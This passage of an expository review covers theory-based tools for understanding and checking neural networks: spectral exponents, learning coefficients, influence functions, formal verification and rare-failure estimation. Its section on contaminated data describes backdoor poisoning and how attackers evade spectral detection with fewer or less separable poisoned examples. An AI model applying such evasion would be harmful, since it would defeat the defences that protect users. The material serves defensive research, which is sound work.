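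The density of eigenvalues λ in the tail is roughly proportional to λ^(−α), where α is the power-law exponent. When λ doubles, the density falls by a factor of 4 if α is 2 and by a factor of 16 if α is 4, so a smaller exponent means more large eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney interpreted a small exponent as a sign that the layer has learned correlations at many scales, and predicted that networks with small exponents would perform better on new data.

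Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested this on hundreds of public models. Their main measure combines the shape and size of the spectrum by averaging α log λₘₐₓ over layers, where α is the exponent and λₘₐₓ is the layer's largest eigenvalue. Among 19 ResNet image classifiers, the absolute rank correlation between this measure and reported accuracy was 0.89, compared with 0.79 for a measure based on spectral norms. In a series of six VGG classifiers, the correlation was 0.93 for both measures. In two shorter series, of four and five models, every measure they tried gave the correct order, so those series cannot show that the exponent adds anything.

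The combined measure wrongly ranked GPT above GPT2-small, which was already known to be the better model. The two have the same architecture, but OpenAI trained GPT on poorer data. The better model should have the lower value, but GPT scored 7.01 and GPT2-small scored 9.62. Martin and colleagues traced this to abnormally small spectral norms in GPT, and pointed out that many of its exponents were unusually large, as their theory predicts for a badly trained model. Their explanation may be right, but they knew in advance which model was worse. A user who didn't know that could not tell whether to trust the combined measure or the exponent alone.

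In 2021 Martin and Mahoney analysed models from a public contest and found that the exponent worked well among networks of the same depth but could fail when comparing networks of different depths. The range of a matrix's eigenvalues also depends on its shape, M/N, even when the matrix is random. Yuanzhe Hu and colleagues argued in 2025 that differences in shape bias the exponents of trained layers.

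The link between exponent and quality also lacks a derivation. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) treats it as a hypothesis, showing how noisy training can produce heavy-tailed distributions of weights but leaving the eigenvalues as an open problem. Some experiments suggest the exponent is more than a by-product of good training. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that penalties favouring heavy tails worked better than conventional ones, though such penalties also change much else about the weights. *Greedy Ordering of Layer Weight Matrices in Transformers Improves Translation* (2023) used the exponent as a quality score for individual layers.

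Each layer has its own exponent, so the method can suggest which layers to examine. In a small image classifier, Martin and colleagues found two layers with exponents far above 6 and took them to be undertrained. A compressed version of the network had no such layers but was slightly less accurate, at 91.02% compared with 91.45%. The exponent can rank similar models, but even a correct reading of it would not identify a particular fault, such as a classifier's reliance on the background of a bird photograph.

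### How tightly the data fix the weights

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, starts from the fact that a network can compute the same function with many different weight settings. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. The exponent λ (unrelated to the eigenvalues above) is the local learning coefficient, the theory's central quantity, which measures how much freedom the weights have.

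With one weight and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The volume is the length of this interval, 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making ε a hundred times smaller shortens the first interval tenfold but the second only about threefold, because w⁴ is flatter near its minimum. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss depends on two weights only through (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount does not change it, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. λ therefore measures how many directions the data constrain, with flatter directions counting for less.

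Nobody can measure such volumes directly in millions of dimensions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, instead take noisy gradient steps around the trained weights, with a pull that keeps the samples nearby, and calculate

λ ≈ (n/log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights),

where n is the number of training examples. Write c for n/log n. If we ignore the pull, the sampled weights follow a distribution proportional to e^(−c × loss). Under this distribution, the average of c × loss is exactly 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, so the formula gives the right coefficients. With a million examples, c is about 72,000, and an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives a coefficient of about 720.

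When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the coefficient was lower and test accuracy was higher. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, so training loss could not have revealed the difference.

In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient while training a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. They used the curve to divide training into stages, which matched changes in the model's behaviour. The model first learned which tokens often follow one another, then longer common phrases. Later it formed an induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase by copying what followed it the first time.

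Results for larger models are weaker. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studied 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Interventions on the model's internal parts identified a circuit that helps it match brackets. The paper also measured how steeply the loss rises around the weights of each of the model's 144 components. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in this curvature tracked changes in the component's effect on bracket matching, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. But most of the agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model, so total curvature is little help in identifying which component has changed.

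Ji and colleagues also found a serious problem with the standard estimator at this scale. Under the usual settings, sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the result. Other researchers had already applied the estimator or related methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters, and those results may need checking. Exact values are hard to derive even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper limits in cases an earlier formula did not cover.

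### Steering training with the coefficient

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the theory to change what a network learns. They measured susceptibilities, which describe how a structural quantity, such as the learning coefficient, changes when one training example gets slightly more weight. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the examples' weights changes the structural quantities by χ dh. Setting χ dh equal to a chosen effect and solving for dh gives the change in the data that should produce that effect.

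One experiment used networks that classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all the training data. The Nested rule requires every bracket to close properly, while the Equal-Count rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules disagree on strings such as "))((", so the training data contained none of them.

Singular learning theory predicts which rule a Bayesian learner would prefer. If two solutions have the same loss, the learner favours the one with the lower learning coefficient by odds of roughly n^Δ to one, where n is the number of training examples and Δ is the difference between the coefficients. With a million examples, a difference of 1 makes the odds a million to one. That gradient descent follows these odds is only a hypothesis, and it probably follows them loosely at best, because some networks learned each rule without intervention.

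Wang and Murfet then trained 100 networks on each of three datasets. Adding strings chosen to raise the coefficient of the Nested solution made all 100 networks learn Equal-Count. Adding strings meant to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count moved training towards Nested, and average accuracy on the separating strings rose from 31% to 50%. But those strings had actually lowered both coefficients, Nested's by more. The theory led to effective changes in the data, although its explanation of why they worked was wrong in one of the two cases.

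The method also required examples of both solutions. Wang and Murfet chose the strings by comparing networks that followed each rule, and they had identified those networks with the separating strings. The method can steer training away from a fault only after someone has found it.

### Tracing an answer to training examples

A developer who has found a wrong answer may want to know which training examples caused it. Influence functions estimate how the answer would change if the model were retrained without a given example. Simon and colleagues count such methods among the practical benefits of theory.

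Suppose the trained weights minimise the average loss over n examples. The gradients of all the examples then sum to zero. If example j, with gradient g_j, is removed, the remaining gradients add up to −g_j, or −g_j/n after division by n. Moving the weights by δ changes the average gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian. To reach the new minimum, Hδ must equal g_j/n, so δ = H⁻¹g_j/n. If a test question has gradient g_test, its loss changes by about

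g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_j / n.

A positive value means that the example had helped the model with that question.

For a model that predicts a single number θ, with loss ½(θ − x)² and training data 2, 4 and 9, the best θ is the mean, 5, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing 9 will change θ by (5 − 9)/3 = −1.33, to 3.67. The actual new mean is 3. The error is large because one example is a third of the data, but it would be negligible with thousands of examples.

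Neural networks violate the assumptions more seriously. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the Hessian often has zero or negative eigenvalues, so H⁻¹ may not exist. Adding a positive constant to its diagonal makes it invertible but changes the quantity being estimated.

The full Hessian is also too large to compute. A method called K-FAC approximates each layer's part of it as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each. Inverting the two smaller matrices gives the inverse of their product.

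Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, took another route. Near its trained weights, a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose input features are the gradients of its output. This makes it a kernel method, meaning that it compares examples through dot products, here between their gradients. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector φ, which roughly preserves the dot products. If Φ is the table of these vectors for all training examples, the influence of example j on the output is

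r_j × φ_testᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_j,

where r_j is the slope of that example's loss with respect to the model's output. The full formula includes a correction factor that would give exactly 3 in the example above, but Park and colleagues left it out because it made little difference in practice.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the errors from these shortcuts. Both the linear approximation and the random projection can seriously distort the ranking of training examples by influence, but very strong influences still stand out from weak ones. The main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples.

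### Comparison with retraining

The most direct test is to remove some data, retrain and compare the result with the prediction, but this takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to check the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training data of a small language model, because it repeated every comparison with 50 random seeds.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed random sets containing 1% of the training data and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with existing methods and 0.96 with MAGIC. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, existing methods did no better than chance, while MAGIC reached 0.97. MAGIC differentiates through the whole training run, following how a small change in an example's weight affects every later step, instead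 of approximating the Hessian.

Like the older methods, MAGIC is a first-order estimate, so its success suggests that those methods fail mainly because of their shortcuts. But the comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and data order, while older methods aim to predict the average over many runs. MAGIC becomes less accurate when more data are removed, and it requires training to respond smoothly to changes in the data. Each test question takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many questions.

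Even when a method accurately predicts the effect of removing random training examples, the examples it ranks highest may not contain the relevant content. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then tested whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. For the pattern in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. The best result was 35% for facts and 30% for pronouns such as "himself", though a simple keyword search found the pronouns perfectly.

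Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on those facts by less than four percentage points. A wrong answer may therefore not come from a small set of bad sentences, and deleting the top-ranked sentences may not correct it.

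### A repair for the attribution method

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why attribution fails. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share that a version of K-FAC recovered fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero.

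Scores for individual tokens showed that the evidence in a document was concentrated in a few tokens, so averaging over the whole document obscured it. The usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, made this worse. Its gradient equals (1 − p) times the gradient of −log(p/(1 − p)), a loss based on the odds, so at p = 0.99 it is only a hundredth as large. The tokens that the model has learned best therefore contribute almost nothing to the scores, even when they state the fact in question.

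Yu and colleagues switched to the second loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. On a separate benchmark, they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained. When documents were ranked with TRAK, changing the loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40%, so the documents ranked highest under the new loss mattered much more.

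Theory guided this repair, since the algebra explained the missing scores and the retraining test could have refuted that explanation. The repair makes attribution more useful for diagnosis, but only after someone has noticed a wrong answer to trace.

### Finding contaminated data

Spectral detection looks for backdoors and doesn't need a known wrong answer to start from. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, such as images with a small coloured patch that are all labelled "dog". The trained model handles normal images correctly but labels any image with the patch a dog, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

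In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry (2018) found that the altered examples in a backdoor attack often leave a trace in the hidden embeddings. Their method takes the embeddings of all examples with the same label, subtracts the mean, and finds the top singular vector, which is the direction of greatest variation. It then removes the examples that lie furthest along this direction, and the developer retrains on the rest.

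A variance calculation shows when the top singular vector of the embeddings should separate contaminated training examples from clean ones. If a fraction q of the examples is contaminated and the average embeddings of the two groups are a distance D apart, this adds q(1 − q)D² to the variance along the line between them. For q = 0.05 and D = 10, it adds 4.75. If the ordinary variance is about 1 in every direction, the top singular vector will lie along this line. The clean examples lie around −0.5 on it and the contaminated ones around 9.5, so they are easy to separate. With D = 2, the added variance is only 0.19, and natural variation, such as differences in lighting, could easily exceed it.

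On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 altered images were enough to make a network mislabel more than 90% of test images containing the trigger. Removing the flagged images and retraining brought this rate to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Theory guides this repair when the altered and clean images are far enough apart.

Attackers can evade the spectral method by using contaminated images whose embeddings are hardly separated from those of clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on such images. In each test, 100 of 800 images were contaminated and the method could flag 135. It found none of the contaminated images in most tests and about half in one, even though it was given the class to search.

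Using fewer altered examples also helps an attacker. In the calculation above, lowering q from 5% to 1% reduces the added variance from 4.75 to 0.99. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that some attacks on models trained on program code succeeded every time with 1% of the data contaminated.

Newer defences use the spectral test as one step among several. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which is for models trained jointly on data held by many participants, uses it to flag suspicious examples before further processing. The spectral test is still useful against careless attacks, but passing it is weak evidence that a model is safe, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some backdoors can evade every efficient test.

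## What can be proved about a particular network?

Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a chosen set, whereas testing shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone tried. Verification checks the network as it is, unlike provable repair, described earlier, which changes a network until its outputs meet a requirement.

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, and a specification, which is a condition the outputs must meet. The verifier searches for a proof that no input in the set violates the specification, or for a counterexample, which is an input that does. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 in each colour value, and the specification might be that the label stays the same.

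Some specifications cover much larger sets of inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of collisions. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, which simulated flights alone could not have proved.

### Interval bounds and tighter ones

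Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, replaces every number in the network with a range. For example, a small network might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so the method adds the two ranges and gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. But the sum is |x|, which never exceeds 1. Whenever one ReLU is positive the other is zero, and the method doesn't account for this because it treats the two ranges as independent.

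The range always contains the true outputs, so a proof based on it is valid. The range of 0 to 2 is enough to prove that the network meets a specification requiring an output below 3, but the method cannot confirm that the output stays below 1.5, even though it does.

Bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. For example, a chain of 20 layers without ReLUs, each multiplying by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) divided by √2, outputs exactly its input, because applying the matrix twice returns the original vector. But interval propagation widens the ranges by a factor of √2 at every layer. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the computed bounds on each output after 20 layers are −1,024 and 1,024.

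*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) measured this effect when intervals were used for part of a more precise calculation. The final bounds moved by about 2.5 in a four-layer network and about 750 in a six-layer one.

The more precise method, CROWN, bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. When x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, the x terms cancel and the upper bound is 1, which is exact. Because the lines are functions of x, their sum accounts for both ReLUs depending on the same x. In larger networks the bounds remain somewhat loose, because a straight line only approximates a ReLU.

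A verifier can remove the remaining looseness by splitting the problem. The second ReLU is off when x ≥ 0 and the first is off when x < 0, so the network is linear in each half and easy to analyse exactly. A verifier that keeps splitting until it has settled every case will eventually find a proof or a counterexample. But a network with n ReLUs can require 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for each ACAS Xu network, with its 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues made the problem manageable by splitting on a ReLU only when the search required it, which was rare in practice.

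### How hard is exact verification?

Katz and colleagues also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. If an exact verifier always ran in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

The proof encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means determining whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if the example clause holds and 0 if it fails. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to equal 0 for every input x excludes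 values such as 0.5. A verifier that can determine whether some input meets this requirement and makes every clause expression equal 1 can therefore solve the formula.

NP-completeness does not establish how slow the worst case must be. To get sharper lower bounds, theorists often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of about n log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, using a separate algorithm. The refutation also disproves the strong version, which concerns clauses of any fixed length.

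The NP-completeness of verification still stands, because its proof never used the hypothesis. Several other results about networks have lost their support:

- In 2022 Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier showed that, under the hypothesis, known exhaustive methods for training two-layer ReLU networks to the best possible fit could hardly be improved.
- In 2025 Froese, Moritz Grillo and colleagues concluded the same about exhaustive methods for several verification problems, including finding the largest output of a two-layer network.
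- In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song used the strong version to argue that no algorithm can closely approximate attention in much less than quadratic time when the queries and keys have large entries.

These conclusions may still be true because, as Fortnow points out, refuting a hypothesis does not refute what people derived from it. He adds that the new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. The algorithm will not make verifiers faster soon either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

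The limit noted earlier is a separate one: under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden faults are provably undetectable.

### The largest networks verified so far

An annual competition shows what verifiers can do in practice. Eight teams competed in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools competed in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which researchers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

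The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 problems set for it range from changes to a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 input values. The winner must have settled some of them, because this problem set was worth 100 points and the winner lost only 56 of the 2,400 points across all 24 sets. The VGG-16 set dates from 2022, so the competition's largest network has not grown in four years. The competition's vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

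Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 27 gigabytes to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Dividing the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed, but the bounds became looser in deeper networks, for the reason given above.

Developers can make verification easier by including the bounds in the training loss, which keeps them tight but reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 57% of normal images correctly. For 35% of images, a verifier can prove that no change of up to 8/255 per colour value alters the correct label. The best defended classifiers without such proofs, mentioned earlier, do far better both on normal images and under a standard attack of the same size. A developer must therefore choose between a modest guarantee and much better performance against the attacks known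 today. When the allowed change is only 2/255, a network trained with bounds labels 84% of normal images correctly, and a verifier can prove that the correct label holds for 66%.

Verifiers also produce errors. In 2026 NeuralSAT, one of the leading tools, returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner returned one. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that separate software can check. Rounding can also make a result unreliable, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network computes with rounded numbers. Near a decision boundary, a property proved for exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs on a computer.

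### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. It turns a classifier into a new one that labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for it. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above one half. Then the new classifier's label cannot change under any alteration of the image whose length is less than

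R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.64. If p rises to 0.99, the radius grows to 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who alters the image moves the cloud. The label changes once less than half of the cloud lies in the region where the original classifier gives that label. Among all regions that contain a fraction p of the original cloud, the one whose share falls fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's original centre, so the attacker has to move the cloud at least that far, whatever the region's shape.

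The formula doesn't depend on the network's depth, architecture or size, so smoothing can handle networks far too large for interval bounds. But p has to be estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude only that p is above 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Certifying a single image this way takes 100,000 runs of the network.

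Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which hides detail in the image. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly, compared with about 76% for the same architecture without noise. It labelled 49% of images correctly with a certified radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and the classifier labelled 12% of images correctly with a certified radius of 3.

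These radii are small for images. An alteration of length 0.5, spread evenly over 150,528 values, changes each one by 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The attack in the earlier example changes every value by 0.007 and has a length of 2.7.

Engineers had tried adding noise as an informal defence before anyone proved a guarantee for it, so the theory of smoothing explained a defence that already existed. The guaranteed radius, however, could only have come from mathematics, because testing cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried.

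### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Verifiers check a network without using an explanation of what its parts do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues asked whether such an explanation can make a proof shorter. They trained one-layer, attention-only transformers to output the largest of K numbers, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

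Suppose there are 64 possible numbers and K is 4. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. A proof can check fewer cases because people can understand how the trained model works. Attention concentrates on the largest number, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. The proof groups the sequences by their largest number, its closest competitor and the last number, which supplies the query. It then checks only the worst case in each of at most 64³ groups, or about 262,000.

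Proofs that used more understanding of the model were shorter, but they often guaranteed a lower accuracy for it, because the explanation left out some of what the model does. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses the method to grade explanations, measuring an explanation's accuracy by the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof.

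The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation describes a weight matrix as a simple pattern plus a remainder that looks like noise. Many such remainders would mostly cancel, like unbiased rounding errors, but a proof has to allow for all of them favouring the wrong answer. As these allowances build up from one matrix to the next, the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful.

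Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the approach to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier published explanations of such networks yielded no useful bound on accuracy, so attempting a proof exposed gaps in those explanations that looser checks had missed.

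Researchers have so far proved much narrower statements about language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) took a model the size of GPT-2, replaced a mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program, and verified the result on 1,280 fixed prompts. The paper stresses that this does not verify the original GPT-2.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two attention heads in an unmodified GPT-2. Earlier researchers had identified both heads as detectors of repeated words. In 60 sentences with a repeated name, Zhang, Huang and colleagues let every entry of the token embeddings vary by up to 0.0005. They could prove that one head kept its strongest attention on the same token in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. Someone who looked only at individual inputs would have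 put both heads in the same category.

These certificates cover only very small changes. The largest that Zhang and colleagues tested, 0.002 per entry, go about 7% of the way to the nearest different token, so the certificates do not cover replacing even a single word. For deeper layers, the reported results also rely on an error term that the team estimated by sampling and then enlarged by a safety factor, so those results are strong evidence but not strict proofs.

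Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined how replacing words with synonyms, a change a reader would hardly notice, affects sparse autoencoders. These networks translate a hidden embedding into a short list of features with readable labels. Existing verifiers cannot handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff checked one layer at a time. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym preserved only about eight or nine of the 20 strongest features.

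They then retrained one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in its loss. The largest error that the verifier could not rule out fell by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 features provably survived a paraphrase. Much of the remaining instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-word replacements, and a better proof technique would not fix that.

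### Estimates that are argued for but not proved

Gross and colleagues suggested that guarantees for typical cases might avoid the build-up of worst-case errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has pursued this idea for several years. ARC makes heuristic estimates by presuming that quantities are unrelated, and revises the estimates when someone presents an argument that the quantities are related.

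The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is an example. Suppose x is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and we want to estimate the variance of the output. Each ReLU has a variance of 0.104, so treating them as independent gives 0.208. If someone then points out that the two are never positive together, we can add their covariance of −0.0625 twice, which lowers the estimate to the correct value, 0.083. Interval propagation ignores the same connection, but it must return a range that contains every possible output, whereas a heuristic estimate aims for the most reasonable single value given the arguments so far. That value can be too high or too low, and its error has no guaranteed bound.

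ARC has tried to use such estimates to predict rare failures. If a model answers a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day, but a million random tests would miss it 99.9% of the time. Training does little to prevent such failures, because it reduces the average loss, and they add almost nothing to it.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared several methods for estimating how often small transformers would output a particular token on random inputs of a given type, such as fragments of computer code. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

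Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate. Suppose a model fails only when six random digits are all 7, which has a probability of one in a million. If we draw each 7 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, the failure occurs in 53% of samples. Each of these samples was (0.1/0.9)⁶, or about 0.0000019, times as likely under the original distribution, so we multiply 0.53 by this ratio to recover the probability of one in a million. For a language model, nobody knows in advance which inputs to favour, so the methods in the paper use the gradient to find them.

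The other approach models the network's internal values. One method collects final hidden embeddings, splits each into two parts, and assumes that the parts vary independently. It can then pair any first part with any second part, so 65,536 samples yield about four billion combinations. Some of these may produce the rare token even if none of the samples did.

The table shows the average error of each approach on two of the small models, using the better method of each kind. The baseline always predicts the same probability.

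| Approach | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Modelling internal values | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Importance sampling | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Importance sampling clearly performed best, an unwelcome result for ARC because that method searches for bad inputs and needs no explanation of the network. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the methods based on internal values still did better than plain sampling.

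The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now has a more specific goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The talk summary describes the underlying conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, which holds that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. Sampling is a demanding standard because its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, however complicated the network is.

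The team moved from language models to simple networks with random weights to develop the theory. This is a sensible place to start, since the calculations behind the 1/√n rule for starting weights already work for such networks. It is also the easiest case, because an estimator for a trained network would have to account for every important dependence among the weights. The wider programme aims to detect misaligned behaviour through such explanations, and the organisation's executive director calls it an ambitious bet in *Returning to ARC*.

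A newer paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), identifies faults in both earlier approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers them and so estimates their probability as zero. It also requires the exact probability of every input, which is available for artificial test distributions but seldom for real user inputs. The method based on hidden embeddings rescales them so that their parts are uncorrelated and then assumes the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. In the ReLU example, x and |x| are uncorrelated, yet x determines |x|. Language models also have a few extremely large internal values, and the paper finds that the false assumption of independence mostly leads to overestimates of rare events.

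The paper proposes a new way of scoring estimates and a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method scores each output by how close it came to the event, then multiplies the probability of reaching the first score level by the probability of reaching the second from there, and so on. A probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 samples per step, that takes about 9,000 samples, whereas plain sampling would need about a billion to see the event once.

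This saving depends on the score rising gradually as inputs approach the failure, so that each level leads to the next. If a fault shows no sign until an exact trigger appears, as might be true of a well-made backdoor, there are no intermediate levels, and the method would have to find the trigger by chance.

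## Is theory needed, or are empirical methods enough?

Mathematical guarantees cover only small networks or small changes to an input, so developers of large models rely mostly on experiments. Researchers have argued since at least 2017 about whether this reliance is a weakness or normal in engineering.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy". As Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* recounts, he granted that alchemists had made real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, while also believing they could turn base metals into gold. He thought machine learning was in a similar position because its methods worked, but researchers often could not explain why. This worried him because developers were starting to use those methods in healthcare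 and public debate.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, called Ali Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has nearly always come before explanation. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He wrote that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only after it has become useful.

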